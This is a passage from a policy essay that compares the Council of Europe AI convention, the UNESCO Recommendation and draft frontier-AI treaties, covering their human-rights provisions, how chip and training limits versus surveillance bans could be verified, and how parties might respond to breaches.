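A training limit has to apply before a system is released, when the convention's research exclusion normally still applies. It also has to bind governments, since a secret project above the limit would most likely belong to the armed forces or an intelligence service. The convention's exclusions would therefore exempt much of what a rule against catastrophic AI needs to cover, so a drafter could not add such a rule without changing Article 3.

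The convention's research exclusion would not usually block two of the four capability prohibitions suggested by the Global Call for AI Red Lines, because they concern release or deployment. These two cover agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure and systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction. Article 16 already calls for governments to require testing before a system's first use, where appropriate, although the tests concern risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

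The convention has no capability prohibition because its drafters set out to protect human rights within the Council's mandate, not to limit training. Even if governments deleted all three exclusions, the convention would still not limit training.

The convention's exclusions are weak evidence about whether governments would put their armed forces under a training limit in a treaty where the United States and China both gave something up. Several negotiating governments wanted room for national security even in a treaty that leaves most choices to its parties. But a government that opened its intelligence service to scrutiny under the convention would have gained no comparable restraint from a rival. Arms-control treaties bind armed forces directly, and governments accept them because their rivals accept the same limits.

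Exclusions also weaken a training limit more than they weaken a use ban. A ban on social scoring that exempts intelligence services still protects benefit claimants. But if a training limit exempts defence, a government can move its largest training run to the defence ministry, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same. A combined treaty would therefore need separate exclusions for each kind of prohibition. These are easy to draft, but some governments would have to accept scrutiny of their military AI under the same treaty that exempted their surveillance.

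### Signatures and ratifications

The convention was not in force on 23 October 2026. On that date the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and news reports up to early December mention no further ratification. The signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel, but not China.

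The convention enters into force only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state, so four more are needed, at least three of them from member states. Fifteen member states have signed, so there are enough candidates. Once enough have ratified, the convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if four suitable states ratified before the end of December 2026, it would not be in force until 1 April 2027.

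Some websites give a different date for the convention's entry into force. An August 2025 update to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, announced that it would enter into force on 1 November 2025, after ratifications by countries including the United Kingdom, France and Norway. The treaty list shows the United Kingdom and Norway only as signatories and doesn't list France separately.

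China could not join the convention immediately because it did not take part in the negotiations. It would need an invitation after the convention had entered into force, and every party would have to consent. This may be a reasonable safeguard for a human-rights treaty among like-minded states, but it would be a serious defect in a treaty limiting AI training, since any single party could keep out one of the two states whose participation matters most.

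### The UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO's General Conference adopted its Recommendation on 23 November 2021, when the organisation had 193 member states, including China but not the United States. The Recommendation states that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." It makes no exception for national security or defence, and the sentence applies to companies as well as governments. But it doesn't define either practice, so a government could accept the sentence and still maintain that its camera network was ordinary policing.

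The word "should" reflects the Recommendation's status as soft law. A government that runs a social-scoring system does not break international law merely by ignoring the Recommendation. UNESCO's constitution does require member states to submit each recommendation to their competent national authorities within a year of the session that adopted it, and to report to UNESCO on what they have done about it. Because these procedural duties are light, China's acceptance of the sentence is weak evidence that it would accept a binding ban.

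UNESCO has developed two main tools to help governments follow the Recommendation. The Readiness Assessment Methodology is a set of questions that helps a government find gaps in its country's laws, institutions, education, economy and technical infrastructure. The Ethical Impact Assessment helps public bodies and developers examine the likely effects of a particular AI system, especially before a public body buys it. Both can reveal problems with a surveillance project, but only if the people responsible cooperate. Neither gives UNESCO a right to inspect a police database or a training run, and the Recommendation sets no limit on training that such an inspection could enforce.

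The United States left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and rejoined in July 2023. In July 2025 it announced that it would leave again, effective 31 December 2026, so it was still a member in early December 2026. Its departure would not change the Recommendation's text, but it would end the US government's duty to report to UNESCO on how it follows the Recommendation.

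## Human rights provisions in draft treaties on frontier AI

Researchers and campaigners have published several draft treaties that would limit the training of frontier AI. The two most detailed contain no use bans. They protect whistleblowers but also let governments search for chips, monitor researchers and forbid some scientific publishing.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the earlier of the two drafts, is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with current methods would lead to human extinction. The draft would set up an International Superintelligence Agency, with a conference in which all parties vote and a 15-member council that takes most of its decisions by majority. The MIRI draft, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, has much the same articles,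 but its council, initially just the United States and China, can act only when both agree.

Other drafts are shorter. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023), founder of the campaign group ControlAI, proposed a text written with Akash Wasil. One article covers whistleblower protection, and another obliges parties to work in good faith to distribute the benefits of safe AI around the world. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would reserve training above a set size for a joint international laboratory and prohibit the largest runs entirely.

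The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues wrote for the Existential Risk Observatory, consists of recommendations rather than treaty articles. National AI safety institutes would audit the largest models and could order a developer to pause. Scholefield and colleagues leave out inequality and harm to the labour market because the treaty ideas they reviewed don't directly apply to those problems. But they count bias among the malfunctions of advanced AI, so an audit could in principle look for discrimination.

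| Provision | Book's draft | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Use bans | None | None |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation; asylum | Protection from retaliation; asylum |
| Privacy in inspections | Inspectors must protect confidential information | Inspectors must protect confidential information, but the United States and China receive everything the technical body learns |
| Research and publishing | Restricts most work that improves frontier AI | Restricts work that materially advances toward superintelligence or undermines verification |
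| Sharing of benefits | Parties may keep supervised chips; optional payments for beneficial uses of AI | Parties may keep supervised chips |
| Complaints by individuals | None; only a party can raise a concern | None; only a party can raise a concern |

### Searches and personal data

To enforce a limit on AI training, a government has to search premises and question people. Under the MIRI draft, anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100 chips (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to declare it and keep it in a monitored facility. Owners could keep ownership of the cluster and use it remotely, and governments might pay them to hand it over early.

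The police would have wide powers to find undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues suggest they could demand sales records, interview technicians and run sting operations in which officers pose as buyers or sellers. Satellites can find the largest data centres, so stings would matter mainly for clusters of about a hundred chips or fewer. The lower the limit on unmonitored chips, the more the authorities would have to intrude on small businesses and private owners.

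If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and less than one after three. They warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they consider monitoring them morally undesirable even if it were possible. This is one of their main reasons for restricting research. Drafters may therefore have to choose between limiting what scientists can study and letting inspectors into people's homes.

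Inspectors would also see personal data. Before a training run large enough to need approval, the developer would have to give the technical body all of the training code and supervised access to all of the training data. Suppose a group of hospitals wanted to train a large model on patient records. The MIRI draft requires a log of who looked at the records and protection against copying, and it bars inspectors from taking data or storage devices away, but it doesn't require anyone to ask the patients' permission. If the hospitals refused access, the technical body could refuse to approve the training run.

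Monitoring continues once a model is in use. Inspectors may rerun a data centre's declared work to check that the operator described it honestly, and that work could include people's private conversations with a chatbot. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to avoid sensitive user data, but they put this in a footnote to their commentary rather than in the treaty. The treaty text allows less intrusive inspection of sites that are sensitive for national security, so a military data centre could get privacy protection that a hospital or newspaper could not.

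The MIRI draft's surprise inspections follow those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, except that the draft makes no allowance for a state's constitutional rules on property and searches. The convention lets a state take account of those rules when it gives inspectors access, while the draft requires access within 24 hours. If a country's constitution requires a warrant, its government might have to break either the treaty or its own law.

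### Limits on research and publishing

Both drafts forbid parties to fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. The book's draft restricts any improvement to frontier methods that would make models more capable or AI development more efficient. It also restricts research on any kind of AI other than machine learning, so a professor developing a new logic-based approach would at least have to accept monitoring.

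The MIRI draft is narrower. It restricts research on better AI chips and work that would bring general-purpose AI significantly closer to superintelligence, sharply cut the compute needed to build it, or help developers avoid the training limit. It encourages research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. The technical body decides which restricted work it will only monitor and which it will prohibit. In an emergency, its head can move that boundary immediately, so lawful research could become prohibited within a week. Researchers may ask the technical body to clarify or change the boundary but have no right of appeal if it refuses.

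Scher and colleagues cite American law on nuclear secrets as a precedent. Since 1946 the law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. American courts have never settled whether this is compatible with freedom of speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The precedent shows that a democracy can keep such a law for decades. It is a less useful guide to the burden an AI ban would impose, because private companies and universities already know and use most of the methods that AI researchers want to improve.

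The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on these rights, allows a government to restrict publication to protect national security if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary. Whether a research ban is necessary depends on how likely catastrophe is and whether a milder measure would prevent it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, conclude that the book's case for its treaty argues at length that superintelligence would be catastrophic, but far less fully that a treaty is the best way to prevent it or that governments must act now. A court would probably question a government on the same two points.

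To enforce the research ban, governments could track where people work if they are active in fields close to the prohibited topics or once worked on those topics, even if that work was legal at the time. The book's draft, unlike the MIRI draft, also provides for tracking these people's whereabouts. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. If governments extended the monitoring to the main chip companies, it could cover about a million employees.

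American and Chinese officials could also interview researchers, and a researcher's home government could supervise the interview to prevent misconduct. Supervision might protect the researcher from foreign interrogators, but it would also make it hard for the researcher to reveal anything the home government wanted to hide.

Each party would have to punish prohibited research in proportion to its severity and strongly enough to deter it. Neither draft spells out the right to a fair trial, so an accused researcher's protection would depend on national law and any human-rights treaties that bind the country. The commentary in the book's draft refers to the 1946 nuclear law, which allowed the death penalty for people who shared secrets with treasonous intent. The MIRI commentary mentions only fines and imprisonment under that law, though it adds that treason can bring harsher sentences.

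The MIRI draft lets a party use military force against AI hardware as a last resort, which could kill people who have broken no rule. The party must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", and the draft provides no compensation for bystanders.

### Whistleblowers

Whistleblower protection is the strongest individual right in either draft. It covers employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who report a violation in good faith, along with relatives and close associates who help them or are at risk. Governments may not dismiss, threaten, prosecute or imprison them for it, and a confidentiality agreement can't stop them from reporting. Parties must also offer them and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear non-proliferation system has no such protection and that governments might have to amend refugee law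 to provide it.

The protection covers only reports about breaches of the treaty or about activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction. It would cover an engineer who revealed a secret data centre, but not a colleague who revealed that the police were using a permitted model to track journalists.

The MIRI draft also contradicts itself on confidentiality. One paragraph requires the technical body to protect a whistleblower's identity and disclose it only when strictly necessary, but another requires it to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. If a Chinese engineer reported a hidden training run under her own name, the technical body would have to pass her report to the Chinese government. She could report anonymously, but investigators could probably identify her if only a few people knew about the run. An exception for whistleblowers' names would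 remove the contradiction. The book's draft doesn't have this problem, because its article on information sharing gives no country an automatic right to see everything.

A whistleblower who suffers retaliation can't complain to the council directly. Another government has to take up the case, and the council then decides whether there was a violation. The MIRI draft would let the United States or China veto a finding against itself, while the book's draft would let a majority of the 15 members find against any government.

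### The drafters' reasons for a narrow text

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the agreement's primary purpose is to reduce the risk of human extinction from superintelligence. Its first article follows the opening article of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which also addresses a single danger. Scher and colleagues add that a halt would reduce other risks, such as mass unemployment and misuse of powerful AI, so people who doubt the danger of extinction might still support it.

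Scher and colleagues also expect "different aspects to likely be covered by different agreements", as happened with nuclear weapons. Governments used three separate treaties to set up the International Atomic Energy Agency, ban the spread of nuclear weapons and reduce American and Soviet arsenals. The researchers are referring to parts of their own plan, such as chip controls and research limits, and they don't discuss human-rights treaties. But if they think those closely connected parts may need several agreements, they have even less reason to add a ban on social scoring.

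Some omissions may be accidental. The people who drafted the book's treaty say they are not well versed in international law, and both texts are meant as illustrations for governments to revise. The omission of appeals and compensation is therefore weak evidence that the drafters would oppose either.

Scher and colleagues answer the objection that their plan could help authoritarian governments. They accept that a government could abuse central control of chips, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. But they think the danger is greater without a treaty, because one to ten people might control a superintelligence with little public oversight. They suggest international control, narrowly defined powers and transparency would reduce the risk of abuse.

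This is a good reason to prefer their treaty to no treaty, at least for readers who think superintelligence could arrive soon. It doesn't help readers choose between their treaty and the same treaty with stronger rights provisions.

Use bans appear briefly in an appendix on how governments might work up to the full agreement. In the first stage, the United States and China would jointly declare that they will avoid using AI for "certain prohibited purposes", which the appendix doesn't list. They would also promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, including election systems. Neither promise appears in the treaty's articles.

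### The case for adding rights

Even a treaty with no use bans could limit the powers it gives to governments and inspectors. For example, it could forbid the police to use information about researchers for anything other than enforcing the treaty, let an independent panel hear appeals against research bans, and compensate people for wrongful searches. These protections would not raise the training limit. Appeals need not delay enforcement, since a ban could stay in force until the panel decided.

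Existing human-rights law covers searches, privacy and speech, but it only partly binds the countries that matter most. The United States is a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, while China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. The AI treaty's own technical body could not join, because the covenant is open only to states. If drafters want inspectors and both leading powers to respect the same limits, they have to write those limits into the AI treaty.

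The case for use bans rests on harms that a training limit doesn't prevent. Barrett and colleagues note that the book's argument overlooks catastrophes that people could cause with less capable AI, through malice or the erosion of institutions. A government can also build a mass surveillance system with models far below the limit. If that government joined the treaty in the MIRI draft, it would have easier access to AI chips than countries outside it, because sales to parties have a presumption of approval and sales to other states a presumption of refusal. The technical body would check that the chips weren't training a prohibited model, but it would have no reason to object to their use for identifying protesters.

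One remedy, selling chips only to governments that also accept the use bans, could weaken the training limit. A government that wanted to keep its surveillance cameras might stay outside the treaty and look for chips elsewhere, and inspectors would then have no right to enter its data centres.

Some proposals have a broader purpose. Legal scholars have led work on a Munich Draft for a Convention on AI, Data and Human Rights, according to the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian research institute CIGI, combines managing global risks with sharing benefits and legitimate decision-making.

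A government could also join a narrow treaty and campaign for rights provisions later. Under the MIRI draft, any party may recommend an amendment, but the council doesn't have to adopt it. An amendment takes effect for every party once the council's members agree, even if the other parties haven't ratified it. The United States and China could therefore block a new privacy rule that every other party wanted, or expand the monitoring of researchers in countries that hadn't agreed to the change.

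## Verifying a surveillance ban and verifying a limit on training

Governments are more likely to accept a treaty if they can find out whether the other parties keep it. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* notes that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on verification. Most of the evidence for checking a limit on training is in hardware, while most of the evidence for checking a ban on mass surveillance is in government files and the experience of the people being watched.

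| | Limit on training | Ban on mass surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| What to observe | How many chips a developer used, for how long and for what | Whom an authority identified, and for what purpose |
| Where the evidence lies | Data centres, chip sales, training records | Contracts, databases, search logs, personal experience |
| Who can see it | Inspectors on site; satellites, for large sites | Officials, contractors and auditors; sometimes the people affected |
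| How certain a finding can be | High at a well-monitored site, lower for hidden sites | High with genuine search logs, otherwise often an inference |
| How fast it must come | Before the run ends, possibly within days | Before the authority deletes its logs, usually weeks or months |

### How much computing each activity needs

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the ceiling in the MIRI draft. Each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100. The run then takes

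10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds,

or about 290,000 chip-days. The developer could finish it with 2,900 chips in 100 days.

Suppose a police force matches 10 million faces a day, at 10¹⁰ FLOP per face. The daily total is 10¹⁷ FLOP, which takes one such chip about four minutes. Even if the estimate per face were a thousand times too low, the police would need only three chips. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At the original estimate, 16 H100s could match about 55 billion faces a day, or roughly seven for every person on Earth.

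Compute monitoring can therefore detect the training run but not the camera network. Lowering the threshold to a single chip wouldn't help much, because even an inspector beside the chip would see only a few minutes of image processing, which looks much the same whether the camera is at a passport gate or a demonstration.

Some surveillance needs far more computing. Suppose a security service runs 10 billion messages a day, each about 50 tokens (word fragments) long, through a language model with 10 billion parameters. The model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so the service needs 10²² FLOP a day, or about 290 chips running continuously. The MIRI draft would require it to declare a cluster of that size. But a model a hundredth the size would need only three chips, and the service could use it to pick out the few messages worth sending to the larger one.

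### Finding the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verification of large-scale AI into four checks. Inspectors must confirm that developers produced their declared models the way they claim, that those models have the required properties, that all use of known data centres is accounted for, and that nobody has hidden a large stock of chips. Strong checks can't make up for a weak one, because a cheat will exploit the weakest.

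The search for chips starts with an inventory. The MIRI draft gives each party 120 days to submit a register of its larger clusters, with the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. The party must update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips count as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction, so an owner can't report working chips as faulty and use them elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that inspectors could start visiting sites and counting chips immediately.

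Finding data centres that a government left off its register is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Such a site can fit in a fairly small building but needs large cooling equipment, which is an unusual combination. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. An image classifier they cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

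The 2,900 chips in the example fall below that limit. Intelligence agencies may do better than the public research the estimate is based on, but a site is harder to find when a government deliberately hides it. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Sales records help to close the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. A million chips would be enough for more than 300 clusters the size of the one in the example. According to *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, large-scale smuggling already undermines American export controls.

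New chips are easier to track than old ones. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI processors, and three firms make the fast memory they need, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory. They could also check a chip's approximate location by timing its replies to servers in known places, because the replies can't travel faster than light. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates a software version of this method as feasible in the near term.

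### Checking what the chips do

A register can't reveal that a developer is misusing declared chips. At the speed in the example, 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, well within the 90 days between updates. Building a new site takes longer. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). Quarterly registers and satellite images might therefore reveal a new site in time, but an existing one needs continuous monitoring.

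Training records are one way to do this. The operator logs what each chip did, and inspectors rerun a sample of the work on computers that both sides trust. They then check whether the unexplained chip time is too little for a prohibited run. The records have to be very precise, because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes only 29,000 chip-days, less than 1% of the 3.65 million that a data centre with 10,000 chips provides in a year. An error of 2% in the records could hide two such runs. Scher and Thiergart also think it would be difficult to build computers that rival governments would both trust with their secrets.

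Sensors outside the chip could reveal false records. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a current sensor to one Nvidia chip and recorded the current while the chip was idle or running a finished model. A program flagged any current that didn't resemble those recordings. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. Earlier programs learned from labelled examples of training instead, and one caught only 43% of training disguised in a way that was absent from those examples.

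Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 2,900 separately monitored chips would produce about 7,900 false alarms a day, although a single alarm is a poor basis for estimating a rate. A more serious problem is that if an operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make the original recordings, the monitor can later miss hidden training without any sign of trouble. Kimpson used one chip and a small model, so the experiment doesn't establish that the method works across a whole data centre.

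Another approach is to intercept the data that passes between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes only a schematic design for a device that would do this, and it leaves the search for undeclared chips to other methods.

Meters built into the chips would be harder to tamper with, but they would take longer to become available. The H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, not to stop owners from falsifying the readings. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, which would then take another four years to become widespread.

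Inspectors also need to evaluate models, because measuring compute doesn't show whether a model can break into other computers. They must first make sure the company has given them the same model it uses. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests in a protected part of the chip that accepts only code approved by both sides. Inspectors could then confirm the model's identity without being able to copy it. Simple versions of this setup should be available soon, but current chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

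For now, a training limit would have to rely on inspectors, cameras, satellites, interviews and intelligence work. In the LessWrong post *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who claims no expertise, argues that a pause today would probably require governments to shut data centres down, and that better tools would let them switch the centres back on. The MIRI draft likewise requires owners to turn off any hardware whose use inspectors can't verify. The lack of mature technology therefore makes a training limit more expensive, but doesn't make it impossible to verify at known sites.

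### Finding evidence of surveillance

The sample use ban discussed earlier forbids authorities from identifying people in public places except to find a named person under a court order. To check compliance, an auditor has to know whom the police searched for and whether a court had approved each search.

Procurement records are a good place to start verifying a surveillance ban, because governments usually buy cameras and matching software from companies. A tender often describes what the system must do, how many cameras it must handle and which databases it must connect to. In 2020 the magazine ChinaFile used tens of thousands of Chinese procurement notices to study the spread of surveillance equipment. A contract is evidence that an authority can use a system, but the authority may never have used it. Records can also miss a capability, because a software update can add face matching to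 cameras that a city bought to count cars. Purchases from secret budgets don't appear in public records.

A database audit gives stronger evidence. Suppose a police watchlist contains 40,000 faces and the courts have approved searches for 300 people. An auditor could see that the police have broken the rule without understanding the software. The auditor could also ask a volunteer who isn't on the list to walk past the cameras, then check whether the system stored the volunteer's face.

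Both checks fail if the police show the auditor a doctored copy of the database. A separate authority could keep the search logs in a form that the police can't alter, and the software company's invoices might provide another count if it charges per search. Auditors also need to see the records before the police routinely delete them, so the treaty would have to set a minimum storage period. The logs contain sensitive personal data, so storing them longer makes a leak more harmful.

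Unannounced visits make it harder to prepare a clean copy. An auditor can see which programs are open, copy the logs and interview operators in private. However, an officer can close a program in seconds, while a developer can't move 2,900 chips out of a building that quickly. The surveillance program's server may also be in another city.

Complaints can lead auditors to places they wouldn't otherwise visit, but people can complain only if they suspect something. *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), a European Court of Human Rights case, concerned a man arrested in the Moscow metro after a solo protest. He believed the police had found him with face recognition. Russian law didn't require them to record their use of it, so he had little chance of proving this. The court accepted his account, partly because the government offered no other explanation for how the police had identified him so quickly.

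Such inferences are reasonable when the government controls the records, because otherwise it could defeat every complaint by keeping none. But they are weaker evidence than a search log, because police can sometimes recognise a protester from an ordinary photograph.

Journalists and leakers can expose systems that official auditors never see. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists documents showing that the agency collected the phone records of millions of Americans. But a treaty body can't arrange a leak when it needs one, and leaked documents may be incomplete or out of date. Leakers also risk prison, so fewer come forward where the punishment is harsher.

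Comparing countries by counting complaints is misleading because a country with a free press and active courts may produce hundreds, while a more repressive one produces none. A supervisory body should treat an absence of complaints as evidence of compliance only if it has had access to the logs and people can complain safely.

A finding of unlawful surveillance is often useful even after several months, because a court can still order the police to delete the data. It needs to come much sooner if the police are using the system to arrest protesters or intimidate voters before an election.

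### Where the methods overlap

The two rules sometimes need the same evidence. For example, an inspector who reran the work of the message-reading system with 290 chips would see both the model and the messages. Baker and colleagues say their methods could also check rules on use, such as a requirement that widely deployed models respect individual rights. However, they limit their analysis to thousands of chips running for several months, so even the 290-chip system would be too small.

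Logs of large-scale use would therefore help with only a few surveillance cases. Sensors of the kind Kimpson tested would help even less, because they can distinguish running a finished model from training a new one but can't identify what someone is using the model for.

Whistleblower channels have a wider reach. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work for many kinds of claim. An engineer at a cloud company might know about both an undeclared training run and a police contract for face recognition. One secure channel could accept both reports if the treaty protected people who reported either kind of breach and its staff knew where to send each report.

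Incident reports could help verify both the surveillance ban and the training limit. A report of a wrongful arrest might expose a secret camera network, while a report of unexplained activity in a data centre might expose a prohibited training run. Operators could use the same form in both cases to record the date, the system, the failure and the harm. But the operator of a banned system has a strong incentive not to report it, so victims and employees would also need a way to file reports.

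Auditors could also share rights of access. An auditor who visits a police computing centre to copy search logs would probably notice a hall with 2,900 AI chips, and procurement records can show purchases of both chips and cameras. The two jobs require different skills, though, and a government that would let foreign inspectors count its chips might refuse to let them read its police files.

### Confidentiality and publicity

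States demand secrecy when they open sensitive sites to foreign inspectors. Baker and colleagues point out that inspection methods have historically had to avoid leaks that would endanger national security. AI companies also have model weights, algorithms and user data to protect. Even the whistleblower programmes that Baker and colleagues propose would keep reports out of public view.

This secrecy is a fairly small problem for a training limit. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, expect verification to help the United States and China cooperate on cross-border risks by making each more confident that the other is keeping its commitments. Inspectors can provide that confidence by reporting privately to the two governments.

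Private reports are much less useful for enforcing a surveillance ban than for enforcing a limit on training, because other governments have little reason to act on them. Residents can't challenge a camera network in court if they don't know it exists. Journalists and campaigners need published findings to put pressure on the authorities, and publicity encourages other witnesses to come forward.

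Suppose a chip inspector reruns a sample of declared work in a state data centre and discovers that a permitted model is ranking protesters for arrest. The inspector can't warn the protesters if the treaty requires confidentiality, but if it allows the inspector to publish the discovery, the government may refuse future inspections, and nobody will be able to check whether the data centre is also training a prohibited model.

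Human-rights inspectors sometimes accept secrecy in return for access. Under the Optional Protocol to the UN Convention against Torture, a subcommittee of experts can visit prisons and interview prisoners in private. It sends its recommendations to the government in confidence and publishes its report if the government asks. If the government refuses to cooperate, the UN Committee against Torture can publish the report anyway.

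This arrangement would work less well for surveillance. Prisoners know they are in prison, and their families usually know too, but people on a secret watchlist may not know they are on it. A confidential report might persuade the police to change their methods, but the people the police had already identified would still not know they could seek a remedy.

A treaty could reduce the conflict by making conclusions public and keeping some of the evidence secret. For a camera network, auditors could publish its purpose, its legal basis, the number of searches and whether it broke the rules, but withhold the names on the watchlist and the identities of people who complained. For a data centre, inspectors could publish whether they had been able to account for its chips, but keep the models and site plans secret.

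Without a duty to report it, a chip inspector could find a banned surveillance system, confirm that it complied with the training limit and leave it running. The treaty could require inspectors to pass evidence of banned surveillance to human-rights auditors, who would decide what to publish. Some governments would then treat every chip inspector as a potential witness against them and restrict access.

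## Responding to breaches and withdrawals

When inspectors or auditors find a breach of a training limit, the other parties have a strong reason to act, because the breach endangers them too. They can impose sanctions, go to the UN Security Council or stop complying themselves. They have less reason to act against a government that breaks a surveillance ban, so its residents have to rely on courts, elections, campaigns and complaints.

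### Answering a broken training limit

Arms-control treaties depend on reciprocity. Each party limits its weapons because the others do, and it can stop if they stop. Finke gives the example of New START, a 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The United States accused Russia of blocking inspections. Russia then suspended its participation in 2023, accusing the United States of non-compliance, and the treaty has since expired. It can be hard for outsiders to tell an honest response to a breach from an excuse.

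The default rules are in Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The United States has never ratified this convention but accepts much of it as customary law. A party commits a material breach if it repudiates a treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. In a treaty with many parties, the others then have these options:

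- all of them together, if unanimous, may suspend or end the treaty, either with the offender alone or for everyone;
- a party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender;
- any party may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position under the treaty.

The last option suits a training limit. If one country secretly trains a model far above the limit, every country that complied falls behind. Any of them could then suspend the limit and train its own model, and that prospect removes much of the reason to cheat.

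Carrying out the threat would not help, because a second uncontrollable AI system does nothing to restrain the first, whereas a second country's nuclear missiles may deter the first country from using its own. The other parties would do better to cut off the offender's supply of chips, and Article 60 helps because it lets them suspend only part of a treaty. Finke also describes proposals for parties to hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding a key. Finke expects that without such a system, the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

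The Vienna Convention's procedure is also slow. A government that wants to suspend a treaty must notify the other parties and wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If another party objects, the two sides must seek a peaceful settlement. A large data centre could finish a prohibited training run within days, so drafters would need to write a faster procedure into the treaty. Article 60 allows them to do this.

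The drafters would also have to decide what a government may do during a suspension. Article 72 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the parties to avoid acts that would obstruct the treaty's return to operation. A new training run above the treaty's limit could obstruct it, because even if the government promised to delete the model later, nobody else could be sure that it had deleted every copy.

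### Why suspension doesn't work for surveillance

Suppose a government breaches a surveillance ban by using face recognition to track its opponents. A neighbouring government that retaliated in kind would suspend the ban and start tracking its own residents, who have done nothing wrong, and the offender would lose nothing. Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, makes the general point that retaliation does a violator of human rights little or no harm.

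Article 60(5) partly deals with this problem by exempting from the rules on suspension provisions for "the protection of the human person contained in treaties of a humanitarian character". Under the Geneva Conventions, for example, an army may not mistreat prisoners even if its enemy does. A ban on tracking protesters plainly protects people, but a tribunal might doubt that a treaty mostly about chips and data centres has a humanitarian character. The drafters could remove the doubt with one sentence forbidding any party to suspend the use bans in response to a breach.

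The opposite case, in which a government cites another's surveillance as a reason to abandon the training limit, matters more for catastrophic risk. In a combined treaty, breaking the surveillance ban would probably be a material breach, since the ban would be essential to one of the treaty's purposes. But the breach would not usually specially affect another state unless, for example, the offender was tracking that state's citizens. Nor would it radically change any party's position under the training limit. The other parties could then suspend the limit only by unanimous decision.

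One treaty can set different consequences for breaching its human-rights bans and its catastrophic-risk prohibitions, and the default rules of treaty law already keep those consequences mostly separate. A government could still use a surveillance scandal as a political excuse to abandon the catastrophic-risk prohibitions, but it could also find an excuse if they were in a separate treaty.

### What human rights treaties have achieved

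Foreign governments rarely retaliate, so a surveillance ban would depend on domestic pressure. Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about how well such pressure works for existing human rights treaties.

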